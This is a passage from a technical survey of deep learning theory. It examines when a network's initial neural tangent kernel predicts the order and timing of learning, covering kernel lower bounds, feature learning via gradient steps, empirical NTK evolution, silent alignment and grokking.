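Karkada and colleagues had measured this exponent before the theory existed. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, one network for each Hermite polynomial, until the error fell to 0.1. Training time scaled as $\lambda^{-1/2}$ on both Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m images. The exponent stayed the same when they changed the depth, width, learning rate, batch size and data covariance, but it depended on the output scale. In the lazy regime the time scaled as $\lambda^{-1}$, as the fixed-kernel theory predicts, and with very strong feature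 learning it scaled as roughly $\lambda^{-0.4}$. They suspect that the last exponent depends on the other settings.

Each of these networks had only one polynomial to learn, always of the same size, so the experiment could not show any effect of the target's coefficients. In the feature ODE, a term with coefficient $v$ has an early error of $v$ instead of 1, so the time becomes $Ca_0/(v\sqrt\lambda)$. The model therefore learns terms that share no coordinates in decreasing order of $v\sqrt\lambda$.

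For the target $h_2(z_1)+3\,h_2(z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ have variances 0.02 and 0.01, the first term's eigenvalue is four times the second's, so a fixed kernel learns it four times as fast. The feature ODE instead learns the second term first, in two thirds of the time the first term takes. The two-mode model isolates this effect because its inputs have equal variances and only the target coefficients distinguish the modes.

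The shape of a term can also reverse the order, but only when the eigenvalues are within a factor of 2 of each other. With variances 0.03 and 0.02, the eigenvalue of $z_1z_2$ is 1.5 times that of $h_2(z_2)$, so a fixed kernel learns $z_1z_2$ faster. The feature ODE, run on each target separately, learns $h_2(z_2)$ about 13% sooner because of the factor of $\sqrt2$.

Staircases change the timing far more. Suppose there are 100 coordinates, each with variance 0.01, and every $c_\ell$ is 1. Then $a_0=0.1$, and $\tilde c$ is 0.1 for $z_1$ and 0.01 for $z_1z_2$. If $z_1z_2$ is the whole target, the network takes about 1,570 units of time to learn it. If the target is $z_1+z_1z_2$, the network learns $z_1$ by about time 41, which raises $a_1$ from 0.1 to about 3.2. By then the kernel's eigenvalue for $z_1z_2$ has risen a thousandfold, although the network has learned almost none of that term. It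 learns $z_1z_2$ before time 200. The initial kernel predicts the order correctly, but with a fixed kernel the second term would take 10,000 times as long as the first, and here it takes about five times as long.

### How well the equations describe real networks

Turnbull and colleagues did not derive the feature ODE rigorously from a network, and they call its agreement with experiments surprising. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 8,192 neurons on 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs. The learning times matched the formulas very well for linear targets. For quadratic targets they matched well, with slight disagreement in the directions of highest variance. Turnbull and colleagues left out cubic and higher-degree targets because the predicted training times were too long.

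For two- and three-term staircases, the loss fell in steps at roughly the predicted times. The steps appeared only when the variances were very unequal; in the two-term case, the first was about a thousand times the second. The predictions got worse with larger variances and smaller learning rates.

The equations don't cover some simple targets, such as $z_1+z_2$. For this target, $A$ starts to mix the two coordinates, so one number per coordinate is no longer enough to describe $A$. In this situation, a fully connected network with one output learns a combined direction.

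The model's most basic limitation is that it has no individual neurons. All the products in $\psi$ pass through the same matrix $A$, so no group of neurons can specialise in one part of the target. Turnbull and colleagues looked for specialisation by measuring how much the input to each of about 8,000 neurons varied across the data. On the target $z_1$, all the neurons changed together and the equations fitted throughout. On $z_1+z_1z_2$, they found mild specialisation and a small drift late in training, but the predicted loss stayed accurate.

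The equations failed on $h_2(z_1)+h_2(z_2)$. The loss fell earlier than predicted, and the first layer as a whole stretched the relevant directions less than predicted. About 500 neurons became orders of magnitude more responsive than the rest, and Turnbull and colleagues think these neurons caused the early drop. The target in the reversal example above has the same form with unequal coefficients, so a real network might not learn at the times computed there.

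Modular addition is another task on which neurons specialise, each in one frequency. The alternating procedure can describe this because it follows neurons individually, but it assumes very small starting weights.

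## Proofs that a fixed kernel needs more data than feature learning

In the previous section's models, the initial eigenvalues ranked the parts of a target in the wrong order or predicted the wrong learning times. Eigenvalues also cannot rank functions that share an eigenvalue. When the inputs have no preferred direction, a simple function of one direction shares its eigenvalue with a huge number of complicated functions. Theorists have proved that a fixed kernel needs far more data to learn the simple function than a network that first finds the direction.

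### One eigenvalue for 171,600 functions

Take inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, with radius $\sqrt d$ so that every direction has variance 1. Theorists call such data isotropic. On such data, the rotation-invariant kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network has the spherical harmonics as its eigenfunctions, with a single eigenvalue for each degree $k$. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) gives an exact count of these functions. It equals the number of monomials (products of input coordinates) of degree $k$, minus the number of degree $k-2$:

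$$\binom{d+k-1}{k}-\binom{d+k-3}{k-2}\;\approx\;\frac{d^k}{k!}.$$

With $d=100$ and $k=3$, this is $171{,}700-100 = 171{,}600$.

Suppose the target is the cubic Hermite polynomial $h_3(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is a unit vector. Someone who knew $u$ would only have to fit a function of one variable, and $u$ itself has 100 coordinates. Apart from a correction that vanishes as $d$ grows, this target lies in the same eigenspace as a random mixture of all 171,600 harmonics, each with its own coefficient. A fixed kernel learns both targets at the same speed and needs the same number of samples for both. The kernel's eigenfunctions don't identify $u$ either, because any orthogonal basis of the eigenspace is an equally valid choice.

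In kernel regression with $n$ samples, total learnability is at most $n$. A rotated training set is as likely as the original, so every degree-3 function of unit size has the same average learnability, which is at most $n/171{,}600$. With 10,000 samples, that is under 6%, and the average error is at least about 89% of the error from always predicting zero. Reducing the average error to a quarter of that baseline takes at least 85,800 samples.

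No method could do much better on the random mixture, because the mixture has that many unknown coefficients. The kernel's ranking is therefore reasonable for a typical cubic function but greatly overstates the difficulty of learning $h_3(u\cdot x)$.

### Lower bounds for fixed kernels

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a general lower bound in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, for isotropic data on the sphere and any rotation-invariant kernel. If the number of samples is below $d^{\ell+1-\delta}$, for a whole number $\ell$ and any small $\delta>0$, the kernel method's error is at least that of the best polynomial of degree $\ell$, up to a term that vanishes as $d$ grows. For the target $x_1^3-3x_1$, a kernel method can't beat a constant prediction until it has about $d^3$ samples.

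This bound holds for any loss function and any penalty. Every kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values, $\sum_i a_i K(x_i,x)$, and Ghorbani and colleagues allow the best possible weights $a_i$, chosen with full knowledge of the target. The bound also applies to the limiting kernel of a fully connected network of any depth, because that kernel is rotation-invariant.

In 100 dimensions, the degree-3 part of the kernel between two different random inputs is typically about 1/414 of its value between an input and itself, so a label at one input gives almost no information about the degree-3 part of the target at another. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* shows that, for sample sizes well between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, the part of the kernel matrix from all degrees above $\ell$ is close to a multiple of the identity. This part acts like an extra ridge penalty,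 and the regression learns in the degree-by-degree stages that Bordelon and colleagues had found.

A finite network that stays in the lazy regime is also limited by its width. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, linearised in the hidden weights, fits only polynomials up to degree $\ell+1$ when $N$ is between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, even with unlimited data. But if the target is a single neuron, a network with one neuron can represent it exactly, and gradient descent on that neuron finds it from about $d\log d$ samples.

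### One gradient step that finds the direction

How does a network find $u$ if nothing in its initial kernel points there? The labels supply the information through the gradient.

The easiest case is a target with a linear part, where the average of $y_ix_i$ over the samples estimates a vector along $u$. The sampling error is about $1/\sqrt n$ in each of $d$ directions, or $\sqrt{d/n}$ in total, so a sample several times larger than $d$ is enough to roughly identify the direction of $u$.

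*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a single gradient step on the hidden weights of a one-hidden-layer network. The inputs are Gaussian, and the sample size, input dimension and width grow in proportion. With that much data, neither the network's initial kernels nor a wide class of rotation-invariant kernels can beat the best linear function of the input. The first update to the weights is close to a rank-one matrix that moves every neuron along the same vector, the sum of $y_ix_i$. Ba and colleagues then fit the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data.

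If the learning rate stays constant as the width grows, the new features are better than the random ones but no better than a linear model. If it grows as the square root of the width, as in µP, one step can be enough to beat the kernel bound. When the target and the activation are both the error function (a smooth S-shaped curve), the test error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. The proof works only for certain pairs of target and activation, and Ba and colleagues expect that most targets need more than one step.

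Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, cover polynomials of any degree $p$ that depend on $r$ unknown directions. Their procedure has four stages:

1. Subtract the constant and linear parts of the labels.
2. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay (a pull towards zero) set to cancel the starting weights exactly.
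3. Draw new random biases.
4. Train only the output weights.

The step works because of the target's curvature. For Gaussian inputs and a ReLU neuron with weights $w$ and output weight $a$, the step moves $w$ in a direction that is, to leading order,

$$\frac{2a}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,Hw,\qquad H=\mathbb E\big[\nabla^2 f^*(x)\big].$$

For a target $g(u\cdot x)$, the average curvature matrix is $H=\mathbb E[g'']\,uu^\top$, so $Hw$ points along $u$. Its length is proportional to the overlap between $w$ and $u$, which is about 0.1 when $w$ is a random unit vector in 100 dimensions. This signal is weaker than the linear signal by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so the number of samples needed grows from order $d$ to order $d^2$.

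After the step, every neuron's input is approximately a multiple of $u\cdot x$ plus a bias, so the kernel formed by the hidden activations depends on $x$ only through $u\cdot x$. Learning the cubic part of the target now requires distinguishing it only from other functions of one variable, instead of from 171,600 functions. Damian and colleagues proved that about $d^2r+dr^p$ samples are enough, compared with $d^p$ for a fixed kernel. Ignoring constants, with $d=100$, one direction ($r=1$) and degree $p=4$, this is about 10,000 samples compared with 100 million.

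The proof requires $H$ to have rank $r$, so that the average curvature covers every relevant direction. The pure cubic $h_3(u\cdot x)$ fails this condition because its average curvature is zero. Adding a quadratic term in $u\cdot x$ would satisfy it, much as the lower steps of a staircase function help in learning the higher ones.

Damian and colleagues tested this in 10 dimensions on a target made of a quadratic and a quartic Hermite polynomial of the same coordinate, each contributing half the variance. Fixed-kernel models learned only the quadratic, so their error stayed at half its original value. As the sample size grew, the error of the network trained by the four-stage procedure fell from its original value to near zero without leveling off at half. The initial kernel predicts two well-separated stages of learning, but here they merged.

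They then kept the trained hidden layer and retrained only the output weights on a different target, a pure cubic in the same direction. When the hidden layer had been trained on at least $d^2$ samples, a handful of samples of the cubic gave a better-than-trivial error. When it had been trained on too few, learning the cubic took about $d^3$ samples, as with a fixed kernel.

Training in one step and then freezing the hidden layer is unusual. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained a network of width 1,500 by more ordinary methods on 2,000 Gaussian samples in 1,000 dimensions. The target was a function of one direction plus a small term in the squared length of the input. All the runs started from the same weights:

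| Training | Test error | Change in the kernel's eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 5 | 0.364 | Almost none |
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 0.369 | Almost none |
| Fixed initial kernel | 0.319 | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 22 | 0.238 | One large eigenvalue separates from the rest |
| Adam | 0.211 | Several large eigenvalues and a heavy tail |

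With the large learning rate, the eigenvector of the separated eigenvalue aligned with the target. Training from the same initial eigendecomposition thus had very different outcomes, depending on the optimiser and its learning rate. This result comes from a single synthetic task, but it agrees with the theory of the large first step.

### How many samples a network needs

For networks, the difficulty of a single-direction target $g(u\cdot x)$ depends mainly on the lowest-degree part that reveals the direction $u$, rather than on the target's overall degree. The degree of that part is the *information exponent*, the smallest $k\ge1$ for which the Hermite expansion of $g$ contains $h_k$. The linear case above has exponent 1, and the curvature case has exponent 2.

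*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results on this exponent, $k$. When $k$ is at least 2, stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample once needs about $d^{k-1}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learners that use the labels only through averages of the form $\mathbb E[y\,q(x)]$, for some function $q$ of the input, need at least about $d^{k/2}$. Damian and colleagues had found the same kind of barrier for targets with no average curvature, although their conversion from noise levels to sample sizes was heuristic.

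This barrier disappears if the learner can use the labels nonlinearly. Let $z=u\cdot x$ and $y=z^3-3z$. The average of $yz$ is zero, so correlating the labels with the inputs does not reveal the direction $u$. But the average of $y^3z$ is 324, so correlating the cubed labels with the inputs does reveal it. Work from 2024 that Chen and colleagues cite showed that a network can pick up such terms by taking more than one gradient step on the same batch.

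The *generative exponent* $s$ accounts for this. It is the smallest $k\ge 1$ for which knowing $y$ changes the expected value of $h_k(z)$. It is 2 for even polynomials, because $z$ and $-z$ give the same label, and 1 for all other polynomials. An algorithm that uses the data only through noisy averages needs about $d^{s/2}$ samples, and never fewer than $d$. These can now be averages of any function of $x$ and $y$.

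Chen and colleagues proved that a gradient-based method for networks with one hidden layer reaches this bound for every $s$, apart from logarithmic factors. For $s \ge 3$, the best earlier guarantee for training a network by gradients required about $d^{s-1}$ samples. If only $k$ entries of $u$ are nonzero, with $k$ much smaller than $\sqrt d$, about $k^s$ samples are enough. The table omits constants and logarithms. Its kernel column gives the number of samples needed to learn the target, and the other two give the number needed to find $u$.

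| Target, with $z=u\cdot x$ | Fixed kernel | Gradient descent, each sample used once | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3(z)$ | $d^3$ | $d^2$ | $d$ |
| $h_2(z)+h_4(z)$ | $d^4$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| $h_4(z)$ | $d^4$ | $d^3$ | $d$ |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | at least $d^4$ | $d^3$ | $d^2$ |

The last target has generative exponent 4, and its lowest non-constant Hermite part also has degree 4. In 100 dimensions, a fixed kernel learns only the constant until the number of samples approaches 4.4 million, the number of harmonics of that degree. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of their method, the number of samples needed to find $u$ grew roughly as $d^2$, as the theorem predicts. Their method uses a modified gradient and deliberately perturbs the weights, so the last column shows what gradient-based training can achieve, and standard training may need more samples.

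### Where the argument stops

All the kernel lower bounds above assume isotropic inputs. If some directions have more variance than others, functions of the same degree no longer all share one eigenvalue. Under the Hermite formula of Karkada and colleagues, a cubic along a direction with 8 times the usual variance has an eigenvalue $8^3=512$ times as large as a cubic along an ordinary direction.

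Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, worked out the effect on sample size. Their inputs have $d_0$ directions with variance $v>1$ and the rest with variance 1, and the target depends only on the high-variance directions. A kernel then behaves as if the input had

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max(d_0,\; d/v)$$

dimensions, and learning a polynomial of degree $\ell$ takes about $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,\ell}$ samples. With $d=1024$ and $d_0=16$, isotropic data give an effective dimension of 1,024. A variance of 8 reduces it to 128, and a variance of 64 reduces it to 16. For cubic targets, this last reduction cuts the kernel's sample requirement by a factor of about 260,000. The kernel then performs as well as if someone had told it which 16 directions matter.

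The advantage depends on the target following the high-variance directions. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that image classification has this property, since smooth, low-frequency patterns account for most of the variance in images and carry much of the information about the label. On unmodified Fashion-MNIST images (small pictures of clothing), kernels and networks had similar accuracy, but the networks pulled ahead as added noise made the images more isotropic.

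Architecture can also split the eigenspaces, even when the kernel stays fixed. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (Xiao, 2022) studies infinitely wide convolutional networks, whose early layers each process small patches of the input. With a fully connected kernel on $d$ pixels, learning the product of two distant pixels, $x_0x_8$, takes about $d^2$ samples, and learning a quartic function of two neighbours, $x_6x_7(x_6^2-x_7^2)$, takes about $d^4$. With a suitable deep convolutional kernel, the quartic takes only about as many samples as the distant product, because the eigenvalue depends on how far apart the interacting pixels are as well as on the degree. High-degree interactions between distant pixels still need many samples, so a cubic function of a direction that spreads over the whole image should remain hard to learn.

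The proofs also assume targets that depend on only a few input directions. If the target depends on all 100 directions, the network has no smaller set to learn and loses its advantage over the kernel. Simon and colleagues list targets that depend on a few directions among the idealised solvable settings of deep learning theory, and compare such settings to the harmonic oscillator in physics. Image labels, or the next word of a text, might also depend on a few directions to which the initial kernel gives small eigenvalues, but the theorems do not establish this.

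## Experiments that follow the kernel during training

To measure how much the kernel of an ordinary image classifier changes, and when, researchers compute the empirical NTK from the current weights at intervals during training and compare it with earlier ones. These measurements are needed because the proofs about sample size use targets that theorists chose to separate networks from kernels. The timing of the changes matters as much as their size, since only changes that happen while the loss is still falling can make a forecast from the start of training inaccurate.

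### Measuring how far a kernel has moved

A kernel on 1,000 data points is a matrix with a million entries, so each study summarizes how the kernel changes during training with a few numbers. Below, $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the kernel matrix $K$, and $y$ is the list of target values.

- The kernel distance between $K$ and $K'$ is $1-\mathrm{Tr}(KK')/(\|K\|_F\|K'\|_F)$. It is zero if one kernel is a multiple of the other.
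- Kernel-target alignment is $y^\top Ky/(\|K\|_F\|y\|^2)$. It reaches 1 only if the target is the kernel's sole eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue.
- The relative energy in the top $k$ modes is the share of the target's squared length that lies along the $k$ leading eigenvectors.
- The effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i\mu_i\ln\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the share of the trace that comes from eigenvalue $i$. It runs from 1, if one mode has everything, up to the number of modes.

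For the neuron with three weights from the start of the report, the numbers are:

| Measure | Initial kernel | Trained kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-target alignment | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Share of the target along the leading eigenvector | 90% | 100% |
| Effective rank (out of 2) | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Distance from the initial kernel | 0 | 0.037 |

The leading eigenvector turned by 18 degrees, although the kernel distance was only 0.037. A kernel can therefore change a lot by one measure and little by another, and none of these measures directly tests whether the initial kernel predicted the right order of learning.

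### The first few epochs

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network with skip connections, as it trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. They measured how fast the kernel changed by computing the kernel distance between moments 0.4 epochs apart. The kernel changed quickly for two or three epochs, then slowed to a low, steady speed above zero. Standard training cuts the learning rate partway through, which alone could slow the kernel down, so they repeated the run with a constant learning rate and saw the same pattern. A wider residual network and a plain six-layer convolutional network also behaved this way.

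During the same few epochs, training settles which region of weight space the network will end in. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network, trained the two copies on different random sequences of batches, and measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. When they made the copies in the first two or three epochs, the error rose to a barrier in the middle of the line, but when they made them later, there was no barrier. Two copies made at the very start share one initial kernel but end in different regions, so we can't predict from the initial kernel which region a given run will reach.

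In their most useful experiment for our question, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linearisation at that point, which has a frozen kernel, and trained that for another 200 epochs. Linearising at epoch 0 gives the fixed initial kernel. Compared with that, linearising after only three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less. Linearising somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 matched the error that the full network reached after 200 epochs.

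This overstates how good the later kernels are. The linearised model starts from the function the network has already learned, so part of its low error at epoch 30 comes from the ordinary training before that point. Fort and colleagues also stopped the linearised training at the point of lowest test error, which favours it in the comparison with the full network.

The fixed-kernel theory excludes large learning rates, which might alone explain the early gap. One experiment tested this by continuing ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the original. For the first few epochs, ordinary training still beat the linearised model from the same starting point, and afterwards the gap closed. So the early movement of the kernel is useful even when the steps are small.

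### Leading eigenvectors turn towards the target

*Neural Spectrum Alignment* (Kopitkov and Indelman, 2019) examines which way the kernel moves during training. A network learned to reproduce the Mona Lisa by taking a position in the image as input and outputting the brightness there, so each eigenvector of the kernel can be viewed as a picture. The network had six fully connected layers of 256 neurons and was trained on 10,000 points for 600,000 iterations of full-batch gradient descent.

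Almost as soon as training began, the top 20 of the 10,000 eigenvectors contained about 90% of the target's energy, and the top 200 contained about 98%. At iteration 20,000, the first few eigenvectors resembled parts of the portrait. Deeper networks aligned more strongly, while adding neurons to a two-layer network made little difference. Kopitkov and Indelman report the same alignment on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and with stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

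As in the fixed-kernel picture, eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues contained higher frequencies, and the network learned mostly along the leading eigenvectors throughout training, although these eigenvectors changed. At the end of training, the top 4,000 eigenvectors held only 10% of the energy of the remaining error, and the error along the bottom 5,000 had barely changed in 600,000 iterations. Rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic may have contributed.

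Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, plotted the kernel's eigenfunctions as a network learned to classify points in a square by whether they lay inside a central disk covering half the area. The network again had six layers of 256 neurons. They trained it on 500 points and plotted the eigenfunctions on a grid of 2,500. During training, circular patterns that followed the edge of the disk appeared among the top eigenfunctions. The twentieth eigenvalue fell from 1.5% of the first at the start to 0.2% at iteration 2,000, so the kernel concentrated on a few modes that matched the classes.

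They then measured a realistic classifier, the 19-layer convolutional network VGG19, on CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, a batch of 100 images gives a kernel matrix with 1,000 rows. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the matrix's largest and average eigenvalues had each grown more than a hundredfold. The eigenvalues grew unevenly, so the effective rank fell below a tenth of its initial value and the top 40 eigenvalues came to account for more than 70% of the trace. Alignment with the class labels rose throughout. In runs where many of the labels were random, the effective rank on the training images fell while test accuracy improved, then rose once the network began to memorise the wrong labels.

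In one experiment, Baratin and colleagues mixed 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits with 1,000 difficult examples, which were either digits with random labels or handwritten Japanese characters. Alignment, computed separately for each group, rose faster and further on the ordinary digits, and on the Japanese characters it increased only later in training. They interpret this as a counterpart in the kernel to learning easy patterns first, similar to the stages in linear networks. The experiment shows that the kernel adapts in stages. But they measured alignment during training and did not predict it in advance, so the experiment leaves open whether the initial eigenvalues would have put the two groups in the same order.

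### Learning rate and optimiser

The kernels' eigenvalues depended on the learning rate in these experiments, unlike those of a fixed kernel. In Kopitkov and Indelman's runs, the top eigenvalue grew until it reached $2N/\eta$, the stability limit for gradient descent on $N$ points with learning rate $\eta$. After each cut in the learning rate, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ grew again, so the product $\eta\lambda_i/N$ stayed roughly constant. With a fixed kernel, halving the learning rate would double the number of iterations that a slow mode needs, but here the growth of the eigenvalues made up for the cut.

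After each cut in the learning rate, the target's energy also spread out over more of the leading eigenvectors. When Baratin and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.003, the effective rank of VGG19's kernel still dropped early, but to a level about three times as high.

In Wang and colleagues' synthetic task from the previous section, small learning rates left the eigenvalues almost unchanged and a large one produced an outlier. To find where the change begins, they repeated the training at a range of learning rates, each time until the loss fell below $10^{-5}$. The largest eigenvalue separated from the rest of the spectrum only above a threshold learning rate, and its eigenvector's overlap with the target was weak below that threshold and strong above it.

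Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the spectrum can stay the same. It covers full-batch gradient descent on the hidden layer of a sufficiently wide network, with a limit on the learning rate. As the width, sample size and input dimension grow in proportion, the total change in the kernel, measured in the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$, stays below a constant. That change is too small to alter the overall distribution of thousands of eigenvalues, but it can still move a few of them, and the authors note that the theorem does not rule out outliers. An unchanged histogram of eigenvalues is therefore weak evidence that the leading modes have stayed the same.

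On photographs, they trained a small convolutional network to tell two CIFAR classes apart:

| Optimiser | Change in the NTK's eigenvalues | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Almost none | 79% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Heavier tail of large eigenvalues | 84% |
| Adam | Heavier still | 86.4% |

A heavy tail helps a network generalise only if the eigenvectors of its large eigenvalues line up with the directions that the target depends on. When Wang and colleagues drew the starting weights from a heavy-tailed distribution, the trained network did worse than a constant prediction. In a task whose target depended on five directions, training with Adam produced a heavy tail that contained them, while the leading directions after gradient descent matched them much less well.

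### Silent alignment

In all these experiments, the kernel changes while the network is learning. But in linear networks with small starting weights, the kernel's eigenvectors can finish rotating before the loss changes noticeably, as the section on solvable models described. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* gives the timescales and conditions.

Take a network $f(x)=a^\top Wx$, a target $s\,\beta\cdot x$ with $\beta$ of length one, and whitened inputs. The starting weights have a small scale $\sigma$. While the output is close to zero, the equations of motion are approximately

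$$\frac{da}{dt}=s\,W\beta,\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}=s\,a\beta^\top .$$

The changes in $W$ are all along $\beta$ and grow as $e^{st}$, so they outweigh the random starting weights within a time of order $1/s$. But the output is a product of two small factors, so the loss doesn't fall until a time of about $\tfrac{1}{2s}\ln(s/\sigma^2)$. Smaller starting weights therefore delay the drop in the loss but not the alignment of $W$ with $\beta$. With $s=1$, the loss falls at about 4.6 for $\sigma^2=10^{-4}$ and 9.2 for $\sigma^2=10^{-8}$.

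From then on, the kernel is a growing multiple of $x^\top(\beta\beta^\top+I)\,x'$. The target direction has twice the eigenvalue of every other linear function, and in a network with $L$ layers it has $L$ times the eigenvalue. Regression with the trained kernel then reproduces the network's final function, provided that several conditions hold:

- The starting weights must be small. In networks with three or more layers, alignment and learning both slow down by the same power of $\sigma$, so shrinking $\sigma$ no longer separates them in theory. In simulations alignment still came first.
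- With several outputs, the slowest mode has to align before the fastest one is learned. For a two-layer network this means $1/s_{\min}\ll\tfrac{1}{s_{\max}}\ln(s_{\max}/u_0^2)$, where $u_0^2$ is the modes' starting strength. For strengths 3 and 1 and $u_0^2=0.001$, the two sides are 1 and 2.7, which is hardly a separation. A tenfold gap would need $u_0^2$ to be about $3\times10^{-13}$.
- The inputs must be close to whitened. Otherwise the first layer initially turns towards $\Sigma\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, and has to turn back to $\beta$ later. If two inputs have variances 4 and 1 and the target is their sum, the early direction is $(4,1)$ and the final one is $(1,1)$. The kernel must turn by 31 degrees while the loss is falling.

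Atanasov and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. Its kernel's alignment with the target had levelled off by about time 50, and the loss and the kernel's scale began to change at about time 300. Regression with the trained kernel closely reproduced the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR images gave a similar result. On unwhitened CIFAR images, the alignment kept changing while the loss fell, and the trained kernel reproduced the network's predictions less closely, though still much better than the initial kernel did.

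Silent alignment is cleanest when the inputs are whitened, but whitening also removes most of what could be predicted from the initial kernel, because all linear functions then have the same initial eigenvalue.

### Delayed generalisation

In silent alignment, the kernel changes before the loss falls, but it can also change long after the training loss has fallen. Some networks fit their training data early and perform well on new data only much later, which is called grokking. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to the network starting out lazy and learning features late.

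In their main example, a network with one hidden layer and activation $h+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$ is trained on the target $\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$, with Gaussian inputs in $D$ dimensions. The initial kernel gives linear functions an eigenvalue of $1/D$ and quadratic ones an eigenvalue of order $1/D^2$, which increases with $\epsilon$. A fixed kernel therefore needs about $D^2$ samples to learn this target, whereas a network that finds the direction $\beta$ needs far fewer. With an intermediate number of samples, the network can fit the training set either with its initial kernel or by finding $\beta$, and only the second solution generalises.

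The network uses the initial kernel's leading modes first. It fits the training points largely with linear functions, which are not part of the target, and the test loss rises. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the hidden weights turn towards $\beta$, the linear part shrinks and the test loss falls. Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and the weights grew during training. Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay shrinking the weights, so they cannot explain this case.

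A small output scale $\alpha$ removes the delay, a larger one lengthens it, and in the limit of very large $\alpha$ the network never generalises on this amount of data. But changing $\alpha$ only multiplies the initial kernel by a constant. As in the mean-field equations, we therefore cannot predict from the initial eigendecomposition how long the network will keep relying on its first modes.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the initial eigenvectors directly. They computed the initial kernel on Gaussian data and trained the network with the kernel's $j$-th eigenvector as the labels. With the first eigenvector, the training and test losses fell together. With the seventieth, the test loss fell only after a delay, and with the hundredth it never fell. The initial ranking therefore gave the right order of difficulty, even though the network left the lazy regime during training. Each run had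 only one eigenvector to learn, so the experiment could not show the effect of unequal target coefficients, which reversed the order in the two-mode model.

With a smaller $\epsilon$, the initial kernel fits the target worse and the delay is longer, but the final test loss is lower because the network has to learn features to make progress.

Kumar and colleagues also removed or lengthened the delay on two harder tasks, MNIST and modular addition, by changing only the output scale. For modular addition, they trained a one-layer transformer with cross-entropy loss and AdamW (Adam with weight decay). They give no formula for the length of the delay and say that the role of adaptive optimisers remains poorly understood.

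Work from 2025 adds theory to this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase, in which the network approaches the lazy solution, and a slower drift to the feature-learning solution. Its review of earlier work describes weight decay as a trigger, without which the transition comes later and is less sharp. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered linear models first, derives the same remedies from such a model, namely larger targets, smaller starting weights or a smaller output. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) accepts the shift from lazy to rich training but considers the causal role of weight size still unclear.

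### When the kernel settles

There is good evidence that the kernel often stabilizes during training, and a defender of eigenanalysis can argue that the theory applies from then on. Kopitkov and Indelman compared the eigenvectors at iterations 20,000 and 600,000. The ten leading eigenvectors at the end lay almost entirely within the span of the top eigenvectors at iteration 20,000, though lower eigenvectors were less stable. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, the kernel changed more slowly after three epochs, and the particle-physics networks mentioned at the start of the report settled into a lazy phase.

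The second part is also right, for each stretch of training on its own. If the kernel barely changes after a time $t_0$, the fixed-kernel solution holds from $t_0$ onwards. But that solution requires the kernel at $t_0$, and because of the closure problem we cannot in general compute it from the initial kernel and residual. We have to train the network up to $t_0$ and measure the kernel, and by then the network may already have learned the parts whose order we wanted to predict.

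A kernel measured early in training may predict the order of learning long before it can predict the timing. In the two-mode model, the initial eigenvalues are in the wrong order, but they cross at time 0.35. At time 0.7, when the loss has fallen by only 4%, they are 0.13 and 0.03, which is the right order. The learning times predicted from this kernel are still badly off, because the kernel keeps growing. If it is frozen at time 0.7, the first mode takes about 8 times as long to reach half its target from that point as it does in actual training, and the second takes about 10 times as long.

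In *How Learnable Grids Recover Fine Detail in Low Dimensions*, Audia, Feizi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to reproduce images from pixel coordinates, and plotted the NTK's eigenvalues at the middle and end of training. A plain network produced a blurred picture. Adding a grid of trainable numbers that the network reads at each position raised the smallest eigenvalue by eight orders of magnitude and recovered the fine detail. When they left the grid's contribution out of the kernel, the spectrum fell back almost to that of the plain network. Differences that large help explain which architecture can learn fine detail at all, even if the kernel changes somewhat between the middle and end of training, but they do not give the order in which one network will learn the parts of an image.

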